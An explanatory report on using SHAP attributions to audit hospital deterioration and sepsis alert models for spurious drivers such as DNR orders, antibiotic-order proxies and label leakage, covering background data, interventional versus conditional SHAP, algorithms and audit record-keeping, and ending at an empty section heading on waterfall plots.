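# Auditing hospital risk alerts with SHAP to find end-of-life orders, medication proxies and other spurious drivers

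## What a hospital risk alert is and when its driver counts as spurious

A hospital risk alert is a notice that software sends to staff when a model's risk score for a patient crosses a set threshold. The score reflects how likely the patient is to have a particular event soon, usually sepsis (a runaway response to infection that damages the organs), a sudden decline that requires intensive care, or death. The model uses whatever the hospital has recorded, so a score may cross the threshold because of falling blood pressure or because of a form that a doctor signed that morning. An input is a spurious driver if it moves the score for a reason that does not serve the alert's purpose, even if it predicts the outcome well.

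SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between one patient's score and a reference level among the model's inputs. An auditor can then see which inputs raised a particular alert and ask whether they should have. The answer depends on medicine and the alert's purpose, and no calculation can settle it.

### From the record to the bedside

RWJBarnabas Health runs the Epic Deterioration Index in 11 New Jersey hospitals, including on ordinary wards. Epic Systems makes the index and the electronic health record it is built into, the database where staff enter measurements, test results, orders and notes. The index's inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI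 Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, counts 31 inputs.

Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates each patient's score from the latest values. Patients with scores below 30 are shown as green, those from 30 to 59 as yellow, and those above 60 as red. Suppose a nurse enters a faster breathing rate, the laboratory returns a worrying blood result, and the patient's next score rises from 55 to 63. The software then sends a message to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to ward patients in trouble. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the message includes the main reason for the alert. Someone from the team goes to the bedside and decides whether the patient needs treatment, an intensive care bed, or nothing.

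The index is a regression model, a formula whose weights, such as how much a fast pulse counts, come from fitting it to past patients and not from a decision by hospital staff. According to The Hospitalist, it predicts a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or death. Because staff decide when to make calls and transfers, the model's predictions partly reflect when clinicians tend to act, which is close to when patients are ill but isn't the same. Scoring the alerts afterwards can also mislead, because an alert that summons the rapid response team causes one of the events it predicted.

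Other hospitals handle alerts differently. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that updates its prediction every 20 minutes, sends a page if the prediction is above the threshold, and then silences that patient's alerts for six hours. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers the same Epic index in a hospital where the alert starts a joint routine for nurses and physicians. Who receives an alert and what they are meant to do next will matter later in this report.

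These systems are widely used, and at least one recent study had encouraging results. On July 23, 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced a study in *NEJM AI* of 23,132 high-risk patients. After 11 New Jersey hospitals introduced the alerts, deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements over the same years could account for some of the difference. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) therefore reports the result as an association. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training. Some of the alerts could still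 have fired for bad reasons even though the overall death rate fell.

### Measuring the alerts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model over 31,951 stays in three Massachusetts hospitals. The model was in silent deployment, meaning it ran on live data but staff never saw its alerts, so the alerts could not affect what happened to patients. A score of 25 or more on a 0-to-100 scale counted as an alert.

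| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The top two figures in the "no sepsis" column are approximate because they are calculated from a rounded percentage in the paper. For stays with sepsis, only alerts in the eight hours before onset count.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event. Here it is 650 out of 4,482, or 14.5%, which is about six false alerts for every true one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every possible threshold, so it can't be calculated from the table. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and this model scored 0.86. Most of its alerts were still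 false because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays, so even a small error rate among the other 96.7% produces many false alerts.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The score was 14 at one system and 37 at another. An auditor who uses the same threshold at different hospitals is therefore comparing different things.

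Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. The table counts each stay once, but nurses receive alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. There is no single correct count, but the hourly one is probably closer to what ward staff complain about.

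A more elaborate model also doesn't guarantee better performance. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 stays in the Yale New Haven system. The Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808, slightly lower than the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate without a computer.

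### What people mean by an erroneous alert

A doctor who calls an alert wrong may mean that nothing happened to the patient. That is a false alert in the strict sense, and the table has 3,832 stays with one. In a live system, the count is less certain than it looks, because a patient the team reached in time has much the same record as one who was never in danger.

The doctor may also mean that the patient did have sepsis but the team was already treating it, so the alert was correct but unhelpful. Researchers can test for this by counting only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues dated that suspicion to the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they fear sepsis). With this restriction, the AUROC fell only slightly, from between 0.82 and 0.92 across the four systems to between 0.80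 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a lower AUROC of 0.75, under one definition of sepsis, for predictions made before the first lactate order. How much of a model's performance comes from reflecting what doctors already suspect seems to vary with the model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so an auditor has to measure it locally.

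The last complaint is that an alert can prompt the wrong response. A patient who has chosen comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life, may well be about to die but does not want a rescue team at the bedside. The usual statistics don't account for this. Edelson and colleagues classified any death on the ward as deterioration and did not specifically exclude patients in palliative care, so an alert for an expected death would have counted as a success.

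Hospitals can use rules to suppress some unhelpful alerts. The New Jersey system, as Pennic describes it, withholds the message if the patient is already receiving comfort care or intensive care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The rule affects who gets paged but doesn't change the risk score or what drove it.

An alert's driver can be spurious whether or not the alert proves correct. A fast pulse and low blood pressure are sound reasons for an alert, even if it turns out to be false because the patient was dehydrated, while a true alert can rest almost entirely on a recent antibiotic order.

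### Four kinds of suspect driver

The plainest kind of spurious driver is a leaked outcome. Label leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested on information that reveals the outcome and would not be available when the alert must fire. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a version that is easy to build by accident. Developers cut the records of septic patients at the onset of sepsis but keep the whole stay for everyone else. Coming off a ventilator then marks a patient as free of sepsis, because it tends to happen near discharge and the septic patients' records stop too early to show it. The model performs very well in testing but loses this advantage on the ward, where it must make predictions before the patient's stay is over.

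Inputs that reflect a clinician's suspicion are harder to judge. Doctors order antibiotics, cultures and lactate tests because they think something is wrong, so these orders are proxies for that suspicion. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues give as one possible reason it performed poorly outside Epic's own tests. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, an antibiotic order was part of the definition of sepsis, so a model with that order as an input would have been given part of the outcome it was meant to predict. The absence of a test can also reflect a doctor's judgment. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues found that their model of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, presumably because doctors seldom order it for people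 who look well.

Lasko and colleagues do not consider this cheating. They point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and they see no reason to withhold the same information from a model. This argument is convincing for a forecast but much less so for an alert, because the people who receive the alert placed the order themselves and learn nothing from hearing about it. The type of driver also depends on timing. An antibiotic order placed before the alert must fire is real information that the team already has, while one placed afterwards is leakage.

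Another kind of driver is a record of a care decision. A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which applies if the patient's heart or breathing stops, records what the patient and doctors have decided, as does a switch to comfort care. Both are associated with a higher risk of death, but neither is a sign of physical decline in the way that a falling oxygen level is.

The remaining kind is the data-entry artefact, where the number in the database is not what its label suggests. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, apparently because whoever prepared the data treated every rate between 40 and 120 as normal and entered normal as 0. The model handled this well within that dataset, but if it were connected to a bedside monitor, a reading of 80 would fall in a range where its training data had no patients.

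### The asthma rule, and why purpose decides

The best-known spurious driver in medicine comes from an earlier project on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on that care.

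The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, but they dropped the networks because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to fit a model whose every term a person can inspect. Asthma again appeared to be protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns the first time, and they may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues' remedy was to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand.

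Lasko and colleagues object to the remedy. The original researchers had data on how patients fare with usual hospital care, but wanted to know how they would fare without it. They stated their assumption that the two outcomes would be similar for low-risk patients, but this fails for patients with asthma. On this account, the model had no error to patch, because people were using it to answer a question it was never fitted to. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because editing one weight does not correct for the next group of patients who do well only because hospitals treat them aggressively. Inspection is still useful, since it revealed the failed assumption, as Lasko and colleagues grant. Caruana (2022) reaches a similar view in a set of lecture slides, which describe the pneumonia model as good for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

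Asthma lowered the score. A driver that does this keeps alerts from firing, so someone who reviews only the alerts that fired won't find it.

By contrast, a DNR order raises the score if the model takes it as an input and learns, correctly, that patients who have one die more often. If the hospital uses the score to compare its death rate with other hospitals', or to offer a palliative care visit, the order may be sensible to include. If the score pages a rescue team, the order is a bad reason to page, because it records a decision and gives no sign that the patient's condition has changed. Holding back alerts for patients receiving comfort care would only partly help, because many treatments can continue under a DNR order. A patient who has one and still wants antibiotics or intensive care would still be scored, and the order would raise the score each time.

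So the same input to the same model can be sound in one use and spurious in another. Before computing SHAP values, an auditor needs a written statement of who receives the alert, what that person should do in response, and how long before the event the alert must arrive.

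## How SHAP divides a risk score among its inputs

An input's SHAP value is its share of the gap between the risk score and the reference level. The calculation comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to split a team's winnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. Each employee's share is the profit he or she adds, averaged over all the groups of colleagues who might already be at work. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this calculation to prediction models. For a risk score, the inputs replace the employees and the score replaces the profit.

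The comparison breaks down because an employee can stay at home, but most models can't produce a score without the lactate result. SHAP therefore replaces the missing values with values from other patients, called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. Nearly every choice an auditor makes about SHAP concerns this substitution.

### The formula

For a model with $n$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

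$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value itself.
- $N$ is the full set of inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The empty group counts too. $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the group.
- $v(S)$ is the model's average score when the inputs in $S$ have this patient's values and background patients supply the rest.
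- The square bracket is the change in that average when input $i$ also takes the patient's value.
- The fraction is a weight. Imagine the inputs switching to the patient's values one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ have switched before $i$ does. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)
- The large sigma means that the results for all the possible groups $S$ are added together.

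In any one order, the score starts at $v(\varnothing)$, the average over the background patients, and finishes at $v(N)$, the patient's actual score. Each step on the way belongs to one input. The steps must therefore add up to the whole distance, and averaging over all the orders doesn't change that:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

So the SHAP values add up to the score minus the reference level.

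Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a score has this property along with two others. One is that a missing input gets a value of zero. The other is that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its SHAP value does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to decide how to fill in the missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a Shapley value reported without stating that decision is underdetermined.

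### A DNR order and a raised lactate

Suppose a model of the risk of death uses two yes-or-no inputs. $D$ is 1 if the patient has a DNR order, and $L$ is 1 if the patient's lactate is raised. The score is in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk and negative numbers mean less:

$$\text{score} = -3 + 2D + L + DL$$

The last term adds an extra point when the patient has both. Among the background patients, 10% have a DNR order and 20% have a raised lactate, and the two are independent. The patient whose alert is under review has both, so the score is −3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 1.

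With two inputs, there are only four groups. The table gives the average score for each, first using the whole background and then using only the background patients with a DNR order, 20% of whom also have a raised lactate.

| Inputs set to the patient's values | Background: all patients | Background: DNR patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (the reference level) | −2.58 | −0.60 |
| DNR order | −0.60 | −0.60 |
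| Lactate | −1.70 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the whole background, the reference level is −3 + 2(0.1) + 0.2 + (0.1 × 0.2) = −2.58. Switching the DNR order first raises the average score from −2.58 to −0.60, a step of 1.98. Switching it after lactate raises the score from −1.70 to 1, a step of 2.70. The two sequences are equally likely, so the SHAP value of the DNR order is the average of the two steps, 2.34. For lactate, the steps are 0.88 and 1.60, so its SHAP value is 1.24. The two SHAP values add up to 3.58, the difference between −2.58 and 1.

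If the background instead contains only DNR patients, every one of them already has the order, so switching it to the patient's value changes nothing and its SHAP value is 0. Switching lactate raises the score from −0.60 to 1 whichever input is switched first, so lactate's SHAP value is 1.6. The model and the patient are the same as before, but an auditor using this background would report that lactate raised the alert and wouldn't mention the DNR order.

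The DNR order's SHAP value falls gradually as more background patients have the order. In this model, with lactate as above, the value is 2.6 multiplied by the share of background patients without the order, so it is 2.34 when 90% lack it, 1.3 when half do, and 0 when none do. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, describe a similar case in which a model treats men and women differently, but gender gets a SHAP value of 0 because everyone in the background is male. They conclude that a value of 0 is not enough to show that a model is fair.

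The DNR input can also receive a nonzero SHAP value when the patient has no order. A patient with a raised lactate and no DNR order scores −2, of which $D$ contributes −0.26, because a few of the background patients have an order and this patient doesn't. Anyone who sees "DNR order" in a list of drivers should check the input's value before concluding that the patient has one.

### Choosing the background data

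The background, or reference group, determines whom the patient is compared with. Ter-Minassian and colleagues explain, roughly, that SHAP takes a random patient from this group, replaces some of that person's values with the index patient's, and measures how much the prediction changes when one more value is replaced. The natural reference group for auditing a ward alert is a random sample of the patients the model scores on that ward. A sample from a palliative care unit would hide the DNR order's contribution almost completely.

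A narrower background is sometimes right. Most patients with a DNR order don't set off an alert on a given day, and an auditor may want to know why this one did. The auditor can find out by comparing the patient only with others who have the order. The 1.6 for lactate is then useful, but it isn't evidence about whether the order matters. It seems sensible to compute SHAP values with both backgrounds and label them clearly.

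Some analysts use a single made-up patient instead of a sample, often one whose inputs are all zero. Chen and colleagues show in the 2022 survey that SHAP values can then depend on how the data are coded. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction for a man. Being male has a SHAP value of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. An all-zero patient is an even worse reference for hospital data, because nobody with a potassium of zero could be alive. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference value, whether analysts choose zero, the mean or the median.

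Which patients are in the background sample matters more than how many there are. The SHAP library's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random background rows for models built from decision trees. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), drawing a new sample changes the quantity that SHAP is estimating, in addition to adding noise. An auditor should therefore save the rows and reuse them when comparing one month's alerts with the next.

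Researchers haven't settled whether the background should contain equal numbers of patients who did and didn't have the event. Liu, Ning and colleagues, in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested this on records from intensive care patients in Boston, 8.8% of whom died. They trained a neural network to predict death from 21 inputs, then compared a background that kept the natural 8.8% death rate to one in which half the patients had died. With the natural background, they marked 14 points on the SHAP plots as abnormal, such as an age whose SHAP value ran against the general trend. The balanced background removed 11 of them. The ranking of the most important inputs, including age and blood urea nitrogen, barely changed. When the researchers also balanced the patients being explained, small models built from the top-ranked inputs generally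 performed better.

Liu and colleagues argue that an unbalanced background has a very low reference level, which probably exaggerates the SHAP values of patients who die. This isn't very persuasive for an audit, because a low reference level is correct if most patients on the ward are at low risk, and an odd point on a plot may be what the auditor is looking for. They found that one of the odd points that remained after balancing, a patient with very high chloride, was probably a real outlier. Balancing also raises the share of patients who died, who are more likely to have had DNR orders. If it raised the share with an order in the worked example from a tenth to a third and changed nothing else, the order's SHAP value would drop from 2.34 to 1.73. The natural mix of patients is the better default for finding end-of-life drivers, with a balanced background as a check on how much the ranking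 depends on the choice of background.

### Two orders that always go together

The two inputs in the first example were independent, but hospital orders seldom are. Take a simpler model, score = −3 + 2$D$, in a hospital where every patient has either both a DNR order and a morphine order, $M$, or neither. The data include the morphine order, but the model never uses it. As before, 10% of background patients have a DNR order. The reference level is therefore −2.8, and a patient with both orders scores −1, so SHAP divides the difference of 1.8 among the inputs.

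Interventional SHAP ignores correlations between inputs, filling in a missing input from the whole background regardless of the other inputs' values. When the morphine order switches first, 10% of the background patients still have a DNR order, so the average stays at −2.8 and morphine contributes nothing. The DNR order contributes the full 1.8 whenever it switches, so it receives 1.8 and the morphine order receives 0.

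Conditional SHAP respects the correlations. It borrows only from background patients who match the values already set. When the morphine order switches first, every matching patient has a DNR order too, so the average jumps straight to −1 and morphine takes all the credit. When the DNR order switches first, it takes all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each receives 0.9, though the model never uses $M$. (Papers also call the interventional kind marginal and the conditional kind observational.)

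Suppose the developers had built the model on the morphine order instead, with score = −3 + 2$M$. Every patient would get the same score as before. Conditional SHAP would again give 0.9 to each order, while interventional SHAP would give 1.8 to morphine and 0 to the DNR order. Someone deciding which column to remove from the model needs the interventional result, because the conditional result is the same for both models.

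In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same behaviour in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs that the model did use. In another test, they used each method to rank the inputs to a loan default model for each applicant, then replaced up to ten of the top inputs with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional SHAP rankings. Conditional SHAP did better when the goal was to learn about the world rather than the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, it ranked more of those 40 near the top.

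They conclude that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, so the choice depends on which one the user wants to understand. An alert audit is mostly about the model, so it should usually start with interventional SHAP. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, go further, arguing that the interventional approach is the right way to define dropping an input in general. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tabular data.

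Conditional SHAP is useful for a different audit, in which the hospital has removed the DNR order from the model and the auditor wants to know whether the score still carries information about it. If the model uses morphine, interventional SHAP will correctly show that the DNR order has no direct effect. Conditional SHAP will give the order credit if it is added to the list of inputs to be explained, which exposes the proxy. Chen and colleagues suggest this use in the 2020 paper for sensitive features that a developer has deliberately excluded, though they acknowledge that a plain check of correlations can also find such proxies.

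Ter-Minassian and colleagues think it is misleading to say that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. In their example, a model adds a patient's cholesterol and blood sugar with equal weight, but their interventional values are −0.5 and −1.5, only because the patient's blood sugar is further below average. So even interventional values depend on the data, as the DNR-only background also showed. And if the model has learned the relationships badly, conditional values won't be true to the data either. They prefer to state the clinical question and choose the reference to fit it. This is better guidance for an auditor than the slogan, although the two papers agree about most practical cases.

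In one of their examples, a model recommends surgery to men and not to women, and men are also more likely to be eligible for surgery. Conditional SHAP gives some of the credit to eligibility, which the model ignores, so the model looks fairer than it is. In the same way, moving half the credit from a DNR order to a correlated measurement could make a model look more clinical than it is.

Conditional values also depend on how many correlated inputs the auditor lists. If a third order always accompanied the other two, each would get 0.6, and the DNR order would rank lower even though the model had not changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general objection that someone has to decide which inputs count as players and which are redundant, and that this decision changes the explanation.

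Interventional SHAP can also dilute credit across related inputs if the model itself relies on several of them. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (Liu and Ungar, 2021) describes a survival model in which systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure each ranked below an index of poverty. When Liu and Ungar combined the three into one input and retrained the model, blood pressure ranked above everything except age and gender. An auditor who can't retrain the model can add up the SHAP values of related inputs, such as all the end-of-life orders, before ranking them.

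Neither kind of SHAP measures how an order affects a patient. Interventional SHAP changes only the model's inputs, and cancelling a real DNR order would not make anyone less ill. It also scores combinations of inputs that never occur in this hospital, such as a DNR order without morphine, and the model may give strange scores for patients unlike any in its training data. A later section covers cases where SHAP misses a fault for this reason.

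### What the algorithms cost and approximate

The formula covers every possible group of inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each added input. The 31 inputs that Pennic counts in the Epic Deterioration Index make about 2.1 billion groups, and each group needs an average over the background. A regression model with no interaction terms avoids this calculation because an input's interventional SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Other models need a faster algorithm or an approximation.

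TreeSHAP works on models made of decision trees. Each tree sends a patient through a series of yes-or-no splits to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from its trees. Only the few inputs tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a patient reaches it, so TreeSHAP can calculate the credit leaf by leaf and add the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a version whose running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added input. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) made the running time grow with the depth instead of its square.

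TreeSHAP has two variants, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Interventional TreeSHAP compares the patient with a background sample and gives exact interventional values for that sample. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of background patients. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a way to count the background patients in advance, so that their number no longer affects the work for each new patient.

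Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background sample. When an input is missing, it follows both branches of a split and weights them by how many training patients went each way. Its developers meant this to approximate conditional SHAP, but the approximation is imperfect. In the morphine example, path-dependent TreeSHAP would give the morphine order 0 instead of 0.9 because no tree would split on it. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), path-dependent values depend on the particular trained trees, while interventional values depend only on the score the model gives each set of inputs. An auditor who wants conditional values therefore shouldn't assume that the path-dependent setting supplies them. Recent versions of the SHAP library default to the interventional method if the user supplies background data and otherwise switch to the path-dependent one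 without warning.

True conditional values are hard to compute for any model. Very few background patients will have exactly this patient's pulse, lactate and age, so the analyst must assume a distribution for the data or train another model to fill in the missing inputs. Chen and colleagues warn in the 2022 survey that the results will generally be biased, and that it's hard to tell by how much.

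If the hospital can run a vendor's model but can't inspect it, the auditor needs a sampling method. Permutation sampling draws random orderings of the inputs, switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and averages the change in the score from each input. KernelSHAP draws random groups of inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. Both methods work with any model, but they give slightly different answers each time and are slow. With 2,000 groups and 100 background patients, KernelSHAP runs the model 200,000 times to explain one alert.

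The 2022 survey compared several of these methods with exact values from TreeSHAP. On datasets with 10 and 79 inputs, the most efficient was a form of KernelSHAP that pairs each random group of inputs with the remaining inputs. On a dataset with 280 inputs, methods that take more samples for the inputs whose contributions vary most were the most efficient. Sampling usually stops once the estimates look steady enough, but the survey cautions that the remaining noise can still change the ranking of inputs. Deep SHAP is a faster alternative for neural networks that passes differences in activity back through the network's layers, but its estimates are biased.

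#### Text

A language model that scores clinical notes breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token-level SHAP treats each token as an input and removes it by deleting it or replacing it with a neutral mask. A note of 300 tokens has about 10^90 possible groups of tokens, so exact calculation is infeasible. The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer arranges tokens in a hierarchy and divides credit among large blocks before dividing it within them. This takes much less computation, but it produces a relative of the Shapley value called the Owen value, which depends on how the software groups the text.

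Words in a sentence affect each other's meaning, which makes it hard to divide credit among them. In "patient declines DNR", the credit given to "DNR" depends heavily on whether "declines" is present, and SHAP averages over both cases, giving a number that describes neither. Sarpong and Commey count this among the main difficulties of explaining text. They regard explaining large language models as largely an open problem, since analysts haven't settled whether to assign credit to tokens, sentences or whole documents. Whole phrases or sections of a note are probably easier for an auditor to judge than single tokens. The auditor must also turn the model's answer into a single number, such as the log-odds that it predicts death, before SHAP can divide it among the inputs.

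### Log-odds or probability

The worked examples used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Many models add up terms on this scale and convert the total to a probability. The same increase in log-odds can raise the probability by very different amounts. Going from −3 to −2 raises it from 4.7% to 11.9%, while going from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73.1%.

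SHAP can divide the probability instead of the log-odds. In the first example, with the whole background, the reference level becomes 9.2% and the patient's risk is 73.1%. The DNR order receives 41.0 percentage points and lactate 22.9. These proportions are close to those in log-odds, but with other models the ranking of the inputs can differ between the two scales. Individual SHAP values can't be converted from one scale to the other. The reference level doesn't convert either, since its log-odds of −2.58 corresponds to a probability of 7.0%, while the background patients' average probability is 9.2%.

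Log-odds suit the technical work because an input's effect does not shrink just because a patient's risk is already near 0% or 100%. Clinicians will find percentage points easier to discuss. The software may set the unit by default, without any notice. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default output is in log-odds for XGBoost, a popular kind of tree model, but in probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn library. The SHAP library's option to explain probabilities for tree models works only with interventional SHAP.

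On either scale, a SHAP value does not measure how much the score would fall without the input. In the first example, the DNR order has a SHAP value of 2.34, but removing it would lower the score by 3, from 1 to −2, because the extra point for having both inputs would also be lost. A later section describes a separate test for whether the alert would still have fired.

### What the audit report should record

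In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend that every analysis state the kind of SHAP, the background and the estimation method, and discuss convergence if the method relies on sampling. Sarpong and Commey offer a longer, ten-item checklist. The table adapts both to an alert audit, and its last column gives the entries for the DNR and lactate example.

| Setting | What to record | Entry for the example |
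|---|---|---|
| Model output | The score explained, its scale, and whether it comes before or after calibration | Log-odds of death, before calibration |
| Inputs | Each input's definition, any grouping, and the unit for text | DNR order and raised lactate, each yes or no |
| Background data | Who the patients are, dates, number, share with the event, and share with key orders | All patients; 10% with a DNR order, 20% with raised lactate |
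| Missing inputs | Interventional, conditional or path-dependent | Interventional |
| Algorithm | Name, software version and any defaults left in place | Exact formula, by hand |
| Sampling | Number of samples, random seed, and variation between runs | None |
| Correlated inputs | Which inputs go together, and how that could move credit | None; the two are independent |

The report on *HepDecide*, a prototype that helps doctors assess chronic liver disease, briefly states that the SHAP values explain the models before calibration and that the tree models used the path-dependent reference. The calibration detail matters for an alert because the threshold may apply to the calibrated score. The prototype shows doctors only the five largest contributors for each patient. Across its three models, the top five inputs overall accounted for 58% to 73% of the total attribution. A DNR order ranked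 sixth for a patient would not be shown, so an audit should keep the complete list for every alert.

Sarpong and Commey also ask for a test of whether scrambling the model's internal weights changes the SHAP values, as it should if the values describe what the model has learned. The SHAP library has a simpler check that the values and the reference level add up to the score. This check catches some software errors, but both backgrounds in the first example pass it, including the one that gives the DNR order a value of zero.

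## Selecting alerts, comparing their attributions and reviewing them with clinicians

SHAP can explain any score a model has produced, so an auditor has to choose which scores to examine. Staff complaints are an incomplete guide, because people rarely complain about an alert that never fired. Computing SHAP values takes only computer time, so a hospital can do it for a whole year of alerts. Clinicians have limited time to read charts, so they can review only a sample of those alerts.

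### Choosing the alerts

The auditor should draw separate random samples of false alerts, true alerts and missed events (patients who had the event without a prior alert). A single random sample of alerts would often be mostly false alerts and would include no missed events, so it couldn't reveal an input that wrongly lowers the score, like asthma in the pneumonia data. It also makes sense to sample alerts for patients who already had a DNR order, were receiving comfort care, or were being treated for the predicted condition. Many of these alerts count as true, so a review of only false alerts would miss them.

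A fairly small sample is enough if the aim is only to discover a fault. If a driver accounts for 5% of false alerts, 59 randomly chosen false alerts have a 95% chance of including at least one that it caused. Measuring how common the fault is takes more charts. If 12 of 60 charts show it, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 32%.

Some apparent errors will turn out to be correct predictions. *Learning From Past Respiratory Infections to Predict COVID-19 Outcomes* describes a model that predicted which patients would need a ventilator. One of the researchers read the charts of 24 patients the model had apparently misclassified. Of the seven false positives, one patient had in fact been on a ventilator, but nobody had entered this in the part of the record that the researchers used for scoring. Two more were extremely ill and came close to needing one. Among the 17 missed patients,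 six had deteriorated in less than a day and another six had scores close to the threshold. An auditor who doesn't check the charts may look for a spurious driver to explain what is actually a recording mistake.

### Fixing the moment to explain

A model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, each with its own SHAP values. For an alert, the obvious score to explain is the first one that crossed the threshold. Later alerts in the same stay are harder to interpret because staff may already have responded to the first or silenced the rest. In a missed event, the score never crossed the threshold, so the auditor needs a rule for choosing which score to explain, such as taking the highest one in the period when an alert would still have been useful. The auditor should write this rule down before anyone looks at the results.

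The inputs must be the ones the model had when it produced the score. Staff correct values and add late notes afterwards, so SHAP values computed from the current database may explain a score that never existed. Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, runs a prediction tool that extracts data at midnight and has results ready at about 8 a.m. Its doctors pointed out that relevant information often arrives in between. A reviewer there who asks why a 6 a.m. blood result didn't affect the score has to know that the model never received it.

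### Reading a waterfall plot

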